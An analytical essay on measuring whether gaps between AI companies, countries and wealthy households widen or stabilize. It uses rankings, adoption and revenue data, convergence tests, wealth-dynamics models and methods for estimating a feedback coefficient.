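| Company | Best score, May 2025 | Rank | Best score, May 2026 | Rank | d² |
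|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 147.1 | 1 | 161.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 144.9 | 2 | 155.1 | 3 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 143.1 | 3 | 158.3 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 142.0 | 4 | 149.7 | 6 | 4 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 141.1 | 5 | 148.9 | 7 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 139.6 | 6 | 153.2 | 5 | 1 |
| Meta | 133.0 | 7 | 154.6 | 4 | 9 |

With d as the change in a company's rank and n as the number of companies,

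rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ [n × (n² − 1)]

The result is 1 if the order stays the same, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if the order reverses. Here it is 1 − 120 ÷ 336 = 0.64. Seven companies ranked at random would score at least that high about 7% of the time, so comparing a single pair of dates gives weak evidence of persistence.

A year later, Meta and Alibaba had replaced DeepSeek and xAI in the top five, a turnover of 40%. The top three companies stayed the same, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind swapped places.

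Time in first place runs from the day a company takes the lead to the day another overtakes it. For the current leader, the figure is only a minimum.

### Who has led since 2023

GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models took the lead between then and June 2026, holding it for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests that GPT-4 may have been an outlier that rivals needed a year to match, or that competition may have become much fiercer since, with smaller and more frequent improvements.

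But a model's time at the top isn't its company's. A lab that releases a better model every two months ends its own lead every two months. Merging successive models from the same company gives a different picture:

| First place from | Company | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | 352 |
| 29 February 2024 | Anthropic | under 100 |
| Spring 2024 | OpenAI | under 100 |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic | 84 |
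| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | 194 |
| 25 March 2025 | Google DeepMind | 22 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | 216 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google DeepMind | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | at least 201 (to the end of June 2026) |

The lead passed between companies only eight times, if models released on the same day are counted together. The median company held it for about twelve weeks at a time, and OpenAI was first on more than 80% of days. The same data can therefore support a headline saying that leaders barely last seven weeks and another saying that one company almost always leads.

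Epoch AI counts a change of leader however small the increase in the estimated score, so some of these changes are within the margin of error. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, ProPakistani reported that it was one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch's revised scores put it 0.3 points behind, so they no longer show that change of leader. A monitor should count a change only if the new leader is ahead by more than the scores' uncertainty, and otherwise report a tie.

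The order also depends on which skills the index includes. By the autumn, GPT-6 Astra was first with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra 164. In November, the top two models were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Hong's 2026 article on how well the pair handle real work, so the same two companies still held the top two places.

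### The order by use and by revenue

Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, tracks the share of its American customers that pay for each developer's AI. This is the best public data over time on enterprise use, although Ramp's customers aren't a random sample of businesses and each one counts equally however much it spends. VentureBeat (2026) gives the shares for April 2025. The October shares come from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025), and the January shares from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026). Anthropic took first place in April 2026, as Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported.

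| Month | Businesses paying OpenAI | Businesses paying Anthropic | Gap (OpenAI over Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | about 32% | under 8% | at least 1.4 |
| October 2025 | 35.8% | 14.3% | 0.92 |
| January 2026 | 35.9% | 19.5% | 0.61 |
| April 2026 | 32.3% | 34.4% | −0.06 |

Even a change of leader doesn't rule out a runaway regime. Anthropic had a quarter as many customers as the leader and overtook it within a year, which looks like stabilization, but the timing is evidence against that. If a negative λ were closing the gap under constant conditions, the gap would close more slowly as it shrank. Instead, the closing sped up, from about 0.08 a month to 0.10 and then 0.22. Either Anthropic's outside advantage was growing, perhaps because its coding products kept improving, or λ was positive and a strong outside advantage overcame it.

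Ramp's later release, *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, still had Anthropic ahead, with 42.4% to OpenAI's 39.5%. These shares can't be added to the table because Ramp changed how it tracks vendors in June 2026. *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* says the share of businesses using any AI is approaching 100%, so Ramp is shifting its attention to how much they spend.

The lead could easily change again. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian writes in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* that OpenAI's Codex does the same tasks more cheaply and that switching costs are minimal. New kinds of product can also reorder the market. The software company Okta describes three generations of enterprise AI since 2022, and the early leader in the first was GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code.

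The revenue ranking has changed leader once in the same period, when Anthropic passed OpenAI in 2026. It covers few firms because Google and Meta don't publish comparable figures for their AI models. The three rankings now differ, with OpenAI ahead on general capability in the autumn and Anthropic ahead in business customers and revenue. The software engineering ranking matches the commercial one, possibly because businesses buy so much AI for programming.

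### Lists that newcomers can enter

Rank persistence also depends on whether newcomers can get onto the list. *Dynamics of ranking* (Iñiguez, Pineda and colleagues, 2021) studied 30 rankings, including rankings of universities, words and London Underground stations. Five were closed, meaning no new member appeared during the period studied, and the rest were open to varying degrees. The top ranks were stable in both the most closed lists and the open ones, but the bottom ranks were stable only in the most closed lists, because members near the bottom of open lists kept dropping out.

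They reproduce these patterns with a model that has no feedback from rank to growth. A list shows the top N₀ members of a larger system of N. Members jump to random ranks at a rate j, which displaces others, and newcomers replace random members at a rate v. If p is N₀ ÷ N, the probability that a member leaves the list between two observations is

F = 1 − e^(−v) × [p + (1 − p) × e^(−j)]

For the top five of 20 companies, with j at 0.2 a year and v at 0.05, F is 0.18, so roughly one of the five drops out each year. The top of the list is stable even though the jumps are random, because a company moves when another jumps past it, and very few jumps land above one already near the top. So if a company stays first for years, that isn't evidence that its lead helps it stay there.

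New companies seem able to enter the ranking of AI developers. By May 2025, Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K2, and Zhipu AI had not yet released GLM-4.5. A year later, the two companies would have ranked sixth and seventh on the ECI, ahead of DeepSeek and xAI. The table of seven companies leaves out newcomers, which makes a ranking look more closed than it is.

Iñiguez and colleagues found that sampling rankings less often raised turnover per observation but left the rate of replacement per unit of time roughly constant. Turnover in a monthly ranking is therefore comparable with turnover in a yearly one only when both are expressed as rates, such as replacements per year.

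### Why persistence misleads in both directions

Fixed differences keep ranks constant in a stabilizing regime. Suppose a leader has better access to talent and capital, so that a is 0.098 and λ is −0.14, and the gap settles at 0.7. Random events also move the gap by about 0.1 a year. These shocks don't accumulate, because the regime pulls the gap back toward 0.7, and its standard deviation stays at about 0.2. The follower would be ahead in about three years out of 10,000. The rank correlation would therefore be 1 almost every year, even though having a lead doesn't make the lead grow.

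Leaders can also keep swapping places while pulling further ahead of everyone else. Suppose A and B copy each other quickly and take turns in first place with a 10% lead, and C and D do the same further down. The gap between the pairs starts at 0.7 and has a λ of +0.1. In the table, 100 is the average of C and D in each year.

| Year | A | B | C | D | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 211 | 192 | 105 | 95 | A |
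| 1 | 207 | 227 | 95 | 105 | B |
| 5 | 302 | 333 | 95 | 105 | B |
| 10 | 703 | 639 | 105 | 95 | A |

Nobody stays first for longer than a year, and the rank correlation between successive years is only 0.6. Someone who tracked only first place would see lively competition but miss that the leading pair's advantage over the others grew from twofold to almost sevenfold. The choice of dates can also mislead, because the correlation between year 0 and year 10 is 1, which makes the rankings look perfectly stable.

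OpenAI and Anthropic might be such a pair. They have changed places in the rankings since 2024, so neither has run away from the other, but this gives no evidence about whether both are running away from the rest.

### Test for convergence within and between groups

Economists have tested for years whether poor countries catch up with rich ones, and two of their simplest tests work for AI companies too. One is the regression of growth on initial level, as for Nvidia's customers. ECI scores can go into it directly:

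gain in points = constant + b × (initial score) + error

For the seven companies, b is −0.60, so a company that was one point further behind in May 2025 gained, on average, 0.6 points more over the following year. Almost all of this effect comes from Meta, which recovered with Muse Spark after the weak Llama 4. Without Meta, b is +0.34, meaning the companies that started ahead gained more. Leaving out the fastest climber isn't a fair test either, but because the sign of b depends on one company, this result can't establish the regime.

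The other test is whether dispersion narrows. The standard deviation of the seven scores was 4.5 points in 2025 and 4.4 in 2026, so it hardly changed despite the strongly negative b. The two tests are linked by

later variance = (1 + b)² × earlier variance + variance of the errors

With b at −0.60, catch-up alone would have reduced the standard deviation from 4.5 to 1.8, but changes unrelated to the starting scores restored nearly all of the lost spread. So a negative b isn't enough to show that the gaps between companies are shrinking. Companies may be changing places, or chance may have made some of them look unusually weak at the start.

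A researcher who ran the tests both within and between groups would see what happened to A, B, C and D. A 10% lead within each pair disappears in a year, which is strong convergence, while the gap between the pairs widens faster the larger it gets. On the ECI, the top three companies in May 2025 were on average 6.1 points ahead of the other four that month and 6.6 points ahead a year later. Excluding Meta, their lead grew from 4.2 points to 7.6. As with the largest chip owners, the researcher has to choose the groups at the start, or the divergence will look larger than it is.

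These tests need only a modest amount of data, but it doesn't yet exist for AI companies. The list of developers should be fixed at the start, include 20 or 30 of them, and keep those that later fail or stop releasing models. Their scores should be on a scale with no upper limit. As with the leader's jumps, the initial scores should come from a separate set of benchmarks.

### Phillips and Sul's test for clubs

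The groups may not be obvious beforehand. In 2007, the econometricians Peter Phillips and Donggyu Sul published a test that finds them from the data. Groups whose members converge with one another but not with outsiders are called convergence clubs. The test divides each member's level by the group average to get a relative level, h. It then measures how far the members are from the average at each date t:

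H(t) = average of (h − 1)²

If everyone converges, H falls toward zero. To test this, the researcher discards roughly the first third of the dates and fits

ln(H(1) ÷ H(t)) − 2 ln(ln t) = constant + slope × ln t

A slope more than 1.65 standard errors below zero rejects convergence for the group as a whole. If that happens, the search for clubs takes four steps:

1. Rank the members by their latest level.
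2. Start with the highest few and add members from the top down, keeping the set with the strongest evidence of convergence as the core.
3. Test every other member together with the core and admit those that don't break the convergence.
4. Repeat the procedure with whoever is left. Members that fit no club are diverging.

AI data don't suit this test well so far. Quarterly scores from the start of 2023 to the end of 2026 give 16 dates, only 11 of which remain after the discard, and a developer's best score stays flat between releases. The ECI's zero is also arbitrary, and H depends on where it is set. If the average score rises from 141.5 to 154.4 and the differences between companies stay the same, H falls by 16%, which looks like convergence. If Epoch had set its scale 100 points lower, H would fall by 42%. The test needs a quantity with a real zero, such as revenue, compute or the length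 of tasks a model can complete. Even with such a quantity, taking its logarithm first makes the result depend on the unit.

Finding two clubs wouldn't settle the regime, because a monitor would still have to estimate λ for the gap between their averages.

### Countries keep their ranks while gaps change

Every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. At the end of May 2025, the best American model scored 147.1 and the best Chinese model scored 142.0. A year later the best scores were 161.3 and 153.2, so the gap had grown from 5.1 points to 8.1. Measured at the end of April in both years, it grew from 7.4 to 9.9. A ranking of the two countries doesn't show this widening, because it changes only when they swap places. Chip controls may explain the widening more than feedback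 does.

Income shows the same pattern over a much longer period. Britain's income per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times as high today, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). The natural logarithm of that ratio doubled from 1.6 to 3.2, while Britain stayed ahead. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo and Stojkoski, 2025) cites the economist Lant Pritchett's finding that the income ratio between the richest and poorest countries rose from about 9 to 45.

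William Baumol reported in 1986 that poorer economies were converging with richer ones, but Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin found in 1992 that convergence appeared only after they held other things constant, such as school enrollment and government consumption. A regression of growth on initial income can therefore give a slope b near zero for all countries and a negative one among countries with similar schools and institutions. For AI, the equivalent controls would be electricity, internet access, skills and access to chips. If b is negative only with these controls, we shouldn't assume that a country without these resources will catch up.

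New technologies now reach poor countries sooner, but that hasn't equalized how much people use them. In Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri's data on 25 technologies in 139 countries, the delay for the internet was about six years. Coefficient Giving points out that the same data show widening differences in how intensively countries use a technology once they have it. Smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa. Ranking countries by when AI tools became available would miss these differences in use.

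Coefficient Giving models a scenario in which AI automates work over 15 years in rich economies and ten years later in poor ones. After 25 years, incomes in the developing world are about a fifth of what immediate adoption would have produced. From then on, the gap could stay the same, shrink as growth in rich countries slows, explode, or close as poor countries grow faster. The ranking of rich and poor countries could stay the same for decades in all four cases.

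The model holds the ten-year lag fixed. It is derived from how much less favorable the cost of machines relative to wages is in the poor country:

lag = time for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

If automation costs halve every three years and a poor country has a tenfold cost disadvantage, its adoption lag is about ten years. In *Catch-up growth after AI*, Latham-Proença (2026) uses falling automation costs to explain both accelerating growth and a constant lag. But if a poor country's wages fall further behind, its cost disadvantage grows. By this formula, doubling the disadvantage to twentyfold would add three years to the lag. The income gap would then slow adoption, which would widen the gap further and contribute positively to λ. Country data could show whether adoption lags lengthen where relative wages fall.

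### Catch-up that depends on what an activity demands

Hidalgo and Stojkoski explain why a country might catch up in one activity and fall behind in another. In their simplest model, a country has a stock r of some capability, such as skilled engineers, between 0 and 1. Activities need that capability with an intensity q, also between 0 and 1. Countries build up the capability by reinvesting what they produce:

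growth of r per year = γ × (1 − r) × (1 − q + q × r)

Here γ is the share of output that goes into investment. The factor (1 − r) slows growth as the stock approaches its maximum, and the last factor is output, which depends more on r when q is high. When q is above ½, setting the derivative to zero shows that growth is fastest at r = 1 − 1 ÷ (2q). When q is below ½, growth is fastest at r = 0. At q = 0.3, for example, countries with none of the capability gain it fastest. At q = 0.9, a country with a stock of 0.44 gains it almost three times as fast as one with none.

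That comparison is of absolute gains. The ratio between two countries' stocks still shrinks in this version, so g falls even when q is high. The result changes in a version where a country can't produce anything without some of the capability. Output is then also multiplied by r^q, and for stocks of 0.2 and 0.1 the feedback on the gap is

- λ = −2.0γ when q is 0.3, so the follower catches up
- λ = +0.07γ when q is 0.9, so the leader pulls away

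The two countries diverge only temporarily at q = 0.9, because the leader's growth slows once its stock is large. A test that ended before this slowdown would classify the gap as a runaway one.

In data on trade between countries and on jobs in American and Brazilian cities, more complex activities tend to grow faster in economies that are already more complex, which agrees with the general prediction. The capabilities can't be observed directly, so the evidence relies on indices inferred from what places export or whom they employ.

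Convergence tests on AI adoption should therefore cover different activities separately. Using a chatbot has a low q because anyone with a phone can do it, while automating car production has a higher q because it requires a car plant, reliable power and maintenance crews. If b is negative for chatbot use and positive for automated production, an index that averages the two could show steady catch-up while the gap in production widened.

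## Measure movement between wealth ranks

AI firms can converge while their owners grow richer relative to everyone else. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google drew level and remained so, an investor with shares in all three could still get further ahead of a household with none. A supplier's owner can profit whichever lab wins. Surge AI labels training data for companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral, and Quartz reports that its founder, Edwin Chen, has an estimated 75% stake, worth about $18 billion. Tests of whether labs are converging would miss this gap, so household wealth needs a separate measure.

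Wealth-rank mobility is how much households change places in the wealth ranking. The best source is a panel, which records the same households' wealth at several dates. A researcher can take the households in the richest 1% at the first date and count how many are still there ten years later. Errors in reported wealth make mobility look too high, just as measurement errors make AI labs appear to catch up with each other when they haven't.

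Panels usually contain few of the very richest people, so researchers turn to rich lists such as the Forbes 400, which ranks the wealthiest Americans. Because the list has a fixed length, the wealth needed to get onto it changes. The threshold rose from $3.8 billion in 2025 (Nairametrics, 2025) to $4.4 billion in 2026 (Huxiu, *OpenAI总裁Greg Brockman身家255亿美元首次进入福布斯美国富豪榜前50*, 2026), so someone whose wealth stayed at $4 billion would have dropped off. A record 590 American billionaires fell short of the 2026 list (Emarat Al Youm, *من هم "الفقراء" الذين لم يدخلوا قائمة أغنى 400 شخص*, 2026), so most people who just miss it are still extremely rich. As with AI developers, it is better to follow everyone on the first list, including those who leave.

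Figures from different lists can't be combined either. Forbes counts just over 3,400 billionaires worldwide, with a total wealth of more than $20 trillion (Scripps News, 2026). The research firm Altrata counts nearly 3,800 but puts their total wealth at only $15.1 trillion (Fortune, 2026).

### A pull toward the average, or away from it

A simple model can connect mobility to the regime. Berman, Peters and Adamou (2016), in *Far from equilibrium*, assume that every fortune grows at the same average rate but with random ups and downs of size σ, its yearly volatility. Each year, everyone also pays a fraction r of their wealth into a pool, which is shared out equally:

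change in wealth = random growth − r × (wealth − average wealth)

In this model, r is the net effect of everything in the economy that moves wealth systematically between rich and poor. (It is unrelated to the r used for returns to software research.) A positive r works like a flat wealth tax that pays for equal grants. A negative r works like rent that everybody pays and property owners collect. The model doesn't separate taxes from rents, so r combines them.

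For two households near the average, λ is −r. But the pull toward the average doesn't keep getting stronger with distance. The gap between a household with average wealth and one that is g ahead of it changes each year by

−r × (1 − e^(−g))

With r at 0.02, a twofold lead over the average shrinks by about 1% a year and a hundredfold lead by just under 2%. Two billionaires who are both thousands of times richer than the average are pulled toward it at almost the same rate, so r hardly affects the gap between them.

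If r is positive, wealth shares eventually settle. *Ergodicity breaking in wealth dynamics* (Stojkoski and Karbevski, 2021) gives the resulting distribution. At high levels of wealth, the number of people with more than w is proportional to w to the power −(1 + 2r/σ²). With r at 0.02 and σ at 0.2, 1 + 2r/σ² is 1 + 0.04/0.04 = 2, so a quarter as many people have more than $2 billion as have more than $1 billion. The table shows the richest 1%'s final share of wealth under this distribution, with σ at 0.2 throughout.

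| r | Exponent | Final share of the richest 1% | Adjustment time (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.25 | 45% | 200 years |
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 27% | 100 years |
| 0.02 | 2 | 14% | 50 years |
| 0.04 | 3 | 7% | 25 years |

After the adjustment time, a household's expected distance from the average has fallen to 37% of what it was. Berman and colleagues also get about 50 years for an r of 0.02, but they calculate it differently, from how quickly the variance of relative wealth settles when volatility matches the stock market's. At a σ of 0.2, the exponent is 2 and the variance is infinite, so it would never settle.

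If r is zero, there is no stable distribution. Trammell's extreme case of unchanging gaps is this model with both r and σ at zero. If r stays at zero but luck is added by raising σ, inequality keeps growing until one person has almost everything, even though being rich gives nobody an advantage. So inequality that keeps rising doesn't prove that λ is positive.

If r is negative, fortunes move away from the average in both directions. The rich gain from the transfers as well as from growth in their own wealth, while the poor go deeper and deeper into debt.

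### Estimates for the United States

Berman and colleagues estimated r for each year from 1917 to 2012. They simulated a million fortunes that matched the wealth distribution of 1917. For each following year, they chose the r that brought the simulated share of the richest 10% (or 1%, or 0.01%) closest to the real one, then smoothed the results over ten years.

The estimated r was negative during the stock market boom of the 1920s and positive under the social programs of the New Deal. It never rose above about 0.02, turned negative in the mid-1980s, and was still falling when the data ended. The negative values "came as a shock" to the researchers, who had expected a positive one. The published version of their paper, *Wealth Inequality and the Ergodic Hypothesis* (2021), concludes that the distribution is inherently unstable on relevant timescales. Schulte (2023) applied the approach to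 several countries and found no convergence in any of them since the 1980s.

A negative r is weaker evidence of a runaway regime than it seems, because r also reflects everything the model leaves out. Suppose rich households own more shares than others, and shares do well for a decade, so rich households' wealth grows two percentage points a year faster. The fitted r would fall by about 0.02, enough to bring even the highest value in the whole period down to zero. That fall would come from what the rich happened to own, and their advantage would end if shares stopped doing well. The 1920s estimate has this problem, and the estimates since the 1980s might too.

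The model also has only one generation, so nobody dies and no estate gets divided among heirs. It describes a closed economy, with no foreign owners or borrowers. When r is negative, debts in the model can grow exponentially, whereas real lenders would stop lending. Stojkoski and Karbevski prove that in any finite population, average wealth eventually swings between positive and negative values because a few extreme fortunes and debts dominate it. A negative r can therefore describe a few decades, but it can't be used as a forecast.

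The wealth shares behind the estimates are disputed too. And since they stop in 2012, they are evidence about the decades before modern AI.

### Why luck alone is too slow

*The Dynamics of Inequality* (Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues, 2016) found a different problem with models of this kind. They can explain why incomes are so unequal at one moment, but not why the top 1%'s share of income in the United States rose so fast after the 1970s.

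Their simplest example leaves out luck. Everyone starts at the same wage, gets the same percentage raise each year, and retires at random, to be replaced by a beginner. If raises are 2.2% a year, someone who earns 100 times the starting wage must have been working for ln(100)/0.022 = 209 years. When raises grow, the shape of the distribution changes first among low earners, and the change takes two centuries to reach people at 100 times the starting wage.

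In a model that includes luck and an average career of 30 years, the distribution as a whole moves halfway to its new shape in about 20 years. Average income takes about 40 years, and measures that give the most weight to the top take up to 100. Gabaix and colleagues raised the model's variance of yearly income changes from 0.01 to 0.025, starting in 1973. The top 1%'s share rose far more slowly in the model than it did in reality, even when they allowed sudden jumps in income.

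They propose two changes, either of which makes the model fast enough. In the first, some people's incomes grow much faster than others' for a while. If this fast growth lasts six years on average and the difference in growth rates rises from 5 to 13 percentage points, the model reproduces the American data. In the second, high incomes grow faster because they are already high. If income is skill raised to the power χ (chi), an increase in χ widens every gap in proportion to its size, and the highest incomes immediately move further above the rest.

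Fast growth by particular people is an outside advantage that lasts as long as their luck or talent. With the second change, λ equals the yearly growth rate of χ. If χ rises by 2% a year, λ is 0.02 until χ stops rising. Gabaix and colleagues calibrated their model on income, but they write that the same criticism and remedies apply to wealth, and they cite studies that find some support for both effects in wealth.

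A group's wealth share can rise because its members run fast-growing companies or because larger fortunes earn higher returns, and the share alone doesn't show which. Chen's company reached its valuation in less than five years, an extreme case of the first effect. To find the second, researchers should compare the returns of people who don't run fast-growing companies, such as heirs with $10 billion and heirs with $100 million.

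### Churn without stability

Volatility produces mobility at the top whatever the sign of r, so high mobility does not by itself show that no fortune is safe or that the system is stable. The table gives the chance that the poorer of two very rich people is ahead ten years later if their fortunes rise and fall independently.

| Initial lead | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6% | 22% | 30% |
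| Fourfold | 0.1% | 6% | 15% |
| Eightfold | under 0.1% | 1% | 6% |

These chances are practically the same for an r of +0.02 and an r of −0.02, because both people are so far above the average. A list of names could therefore have the same turnover in both regimes. But r does change how the very rich as a group compare with everyone else. Over the same ten years, a group that starts far above the average can expect its wealth relative to the average to fall by about 18% if r is +0.02 and to rise by about 22% if r is −0.02.

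The table also shows why mobility tends to fall as inequality rises. If a typical lead grows from twofold to eightfold and σ stays at 0.2, overtaking becomes about 20 times rarer, even if nobody's chances of a good or bad year change. A fall in turnover is informative only if volatility hasn't fallen too.

### The richest Americans in 2025 and 2026

Turnover on the Forbes 400 rose sharply in 2026. The 2025 list had 14 newcomers, including two founders of the cloud company CoreWeave (GOBankingRates, *14 Billionaires Who Are New to the Forbes 400 List in 2025*). The 2026 list had 34, worth a combined $321 billion (Express News, *اے آئی سے ارب پتی بننے والے 2026 کی امیر ترین افراد*, 2026). Fifteen of them came from technology, mostly AI.

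| AI newcomer in 2026 | Company | Wealth ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI | 25.5 |
| Brett Adcock | Figure (robots) | 23.4 |
| Six co-founders | Anthropic | 15.5 each |
| Steven Hao | Cognition (coding agents) | 5.8 |

These nine people have $148 billion, or 46% of all the newcomers' wealth. The number of people under 40 on the list rose from four to ten, and seven of the ten owe their fortunes directly to AI.

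Newcomers still account for little of the growth in top wealth. The 400 had $8 trillion in total in 2026, an increase of $1.4 trillion, as CultureMap Austin's *8 Austin billionaires land on Forbes' 2026 list of richest Americans* (2026) reports. Dividing $321 billion by $1.4 trillion gives 23%, but that ignores the people the newcomers replaced:

growth of the list = gains of those who stayed + newcomers' wealth − leavers' earlier wealth

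Each of the 34 people who left had at least $3.8 billion the year before, or $129 billion together. Newcomers therefore added at most $192 billion, which is 14% of the growth, and at least 86% went to people who were already on the list. (This leaves aside anyone who returned after an absence.)

The same figures allow a rough correction for the way a list replaces losers with winners. The list's total grew by 21%, but the wealth of the 400 people on it in 2025 grew by only 16% to 19%, to between $7.68 trillion and $7.83 trillion, depending on how much those who dropped off still had. If average American wealth grew more slowly than that, which is likely, the fitted r for the year would be negative, though it would mostly reflect one year's share prices.

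AI also increased much of the established wealth. In its 2026 world list, Forbes found that technology billionaires had gained $1.1 trillion in a year. About 70% of that went to four people who were already among the richest in the world: Elon Musk, Google's founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Twenty people hold half of the Forbes 400's wealth, according to Prime's *Forbes* (2026). They average $200 billion each, while the other 380 average about $10.5 billion, a gap of 2.9 in natural logs, so turnover near the list's threshold hardly affects the top 20.

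### Who owns the AI companies

A person's wealth rank depends more on how much of a company they own than on their job there. Brockman, OpenAI's president, owns slightly less than 3% of the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has no direct stake and, with $3.3 billion, didn't make the list. Owners' fortunes can change within weeks as share prices move. FutureSearch values the holdings of Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's co-founders, at about $24 billion after the company's share sale in November 2026, compared with $15.5 billion on Forbes's list in September. He had sold only 1.4% of his shares.

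Founders are a tiny part of the population, and most households that own AI shares do so indirectly. A saver with an index fund owns a little of Microsoft and Amazon, and through them a little of the labs in which those companies have invested. What matters for the gap between households is how much of each one's wealth is in AI:

growth of gap = (AI share of leader's wealth − AI share of follower's wealth) × extra return on AI shares

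Suppose a rich household has 30% of its wealth in AI companies and a mid-wealth household has 10%. If AI shares return 20 percentage points more than other assets in a year, the rich household's wealth grows by 4 percentage points more than the other's, and the relative gap between them widens. If AI shares return 25 points less, as chip shares might have in the autumn of 2026, the rich household's wealth grows by 5 points less and the gap narrows. If both households had 30% in AI companies, AI shares could double without changing the relative gap.

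This becomes feedback if the AI share of wealth rises steadily with wealth. Suppose it is five percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in wealth. A tenfold increase is a gap of 2.3, so with an extra return of 20 points,

λ = (0.05 ÷ 2.3) × 0.20 ≈ 0.004

At that rate a gap takes about 160 years to double. With an extra return of 100 percentage points a year, λ would be 0.022 and the gap would double in 32 years, but no asset sustains that return for long. When AI shares do worse than other assets, this part of λ turns negative. Share ownership can change household gaps a lot in a few years, but it would drive a runaway gap only if AI shares outperformed for decades or the rich held a much larger part of their wealth in them.

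To estimate this, a survey would have to record each wealth group's AI holdings, including those held through funds and pensions. It should treat shares in private companies separately. Most households couldn't buy Anthropic's shares directly until November 2026, after its founders and early investors had already made most of their gains. Early access is an outside advantage if people get it by working in the right place, but it adds to λ if they get it because they are rich.

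### Why this indicator arrives late

A founder's fortune appears on a list only after someone has put a price on the company. Until the company sells shares to the public, that price comes from occasional funding rounds. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in his diary in 2017 about what would get him to $1 billion, and he joined the Forbes 400 nine years later. OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion in March 2026, and by September investors were discussing $1.2 trillion. At that price, Brockman's fortune would rise by about $10 billion, although he would own the same shares as before.

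Asset prices also depend on expected profits, so fortunes can jump long before a lead in AI produces any profit. Such a jump is early evidence of what investors believe. It takes much longer to find out whether the wealth then helps its owners get further ahead.

Common shocks are the main reason. Following more billionaires averages out individual luck, but a rise in technology shares lifts most of them together. Suppose such shocks move the top group's wealth relative to the average by about 10% a year. To tell an r of −0.02 from one of +0.02 with reasonable confidence then takes about

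(2 × 0.10 ÷ 0.04)² = 25 years

Better data would shorten the publication delay, which was four years in the first study by Berman and colleagues, but it would not shorten the 25 years. Anyone who needs an answer sooner should measure returns by size of fortune and AI holdings by wealth group. Both can be recorded every year and would change before the ranks do.

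## Combine the indicators and judge when the evidence is enough

To judge whether a gap is runaway or stable, a monitor can estimate the self-feedback coefficient λ directly from the gap's history, but this takes many years of data. It is faster to measure copying, learning and reinvestment separately and calculate λ from them, but this combines the errors of all the measurements. Neither method will give a certain answer soon, so the monitor also has to decide how much evidence is enough.

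### Estimate λ from a gap's history

For the direct method, measure the gap once a year and regress each year's gap on the one before:

next year's gap = constant + φ × this year's gap + random shock

The slope φ equals e^λ, so λ is ln φ. (This φ is unrelated to the outside advantage φ in Sytsma's model.) The regime is stabilizing if φ is below 1 (a λ of −0.14 gives 0.87) and runaway if φ is above 1 (a λ of +0.1 gives 1.11).

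In a stabilizing regime, the standard error of the slope, which is the typical size of its random error, is about

√((1 − φ²) ÷ number of years)

With φ at 0.87 and ten years of data, the standard error is 0.16. The two slopes differ by 0.24, or 1.5 standard errors, so a decade of yearly data can't reliably distinguish them. It would take 17 or 18 years of data to separate them by two standard errors, and about 34 years to reach the 2.8 that researchers usually want before they start a study. Smaller shocks wouldn't help, because they also leave less variation in the gap from which to estimate the slope.

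The estimate is also biased downward in short samples. The regression doesn't know the gap's resting size and has to infer it from the sample's own average. Almost any series crosses its own average within ten years, so it looks as if something were pulling it back. A standard approximation for the bias is

−(1 + 3φ) ÷ number of years

For a φ of 0.87 and ten years of data, the bias is −0.36, so the average estimate would be about 0.51. For a φ of 1, the border between the regimes, the average estimate would be about 0.6. An analyst who estimates φ at 0.87 from ten years of data might report a gap with a half-life of five years, but a gap on the border would usually produce a lower estimate.

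The best correction is to simulate thousands of ten-year series for each candidate value of λ, run the same regression on all of them, and keep the candidates that often produce an estimate close to the one from the real data. With ten years of data, the range that remains will usually include both positive and negative values.

### What more observations add

Measuring the gap monthly instead of yearly gives 120 observations in a decade instead of ten, but hardly any more information about λ. For a true λ of −0.14, the standard error of λ falls only from 0.18 to 0.17. Perron and Shiller (1984), in *Testing the Random Walk Hypothesis*, likewise found that, over a wide range of cases, a closely related test's ability to detect a pull toward the average depended more on the number of years covered than on the number of observations.

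Monthly data can make the estimate worse. Suppose the gap's true standard deviation is 0.2 and each measurement has a random error of 0.05. Even with a very long series, a yearly regression would give a λ of −0.20 instead of the true value of −0.14. A monthly regression would give −0.87, because most of the month-to-month movement is measurement error that disappears by the next reading. Monthly figures are still useful for dating a shock or a change of regime, but analysts should compare readings a year apart when using them to estimate λ.

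Adding pairs of leaders and followers helps much more, if the pairs are independent. Twenty independent pairs would reduce the standard error of the slope from 0.16 to 0.035. But twenty followers of the same leader all fall behind when that leader has a good year. If the leader's shocks are as large as each follower's, the twenty pairs contain about as much information as three and a half independent pairs, and even a thousand followers would provide no more information than four independent pairs.

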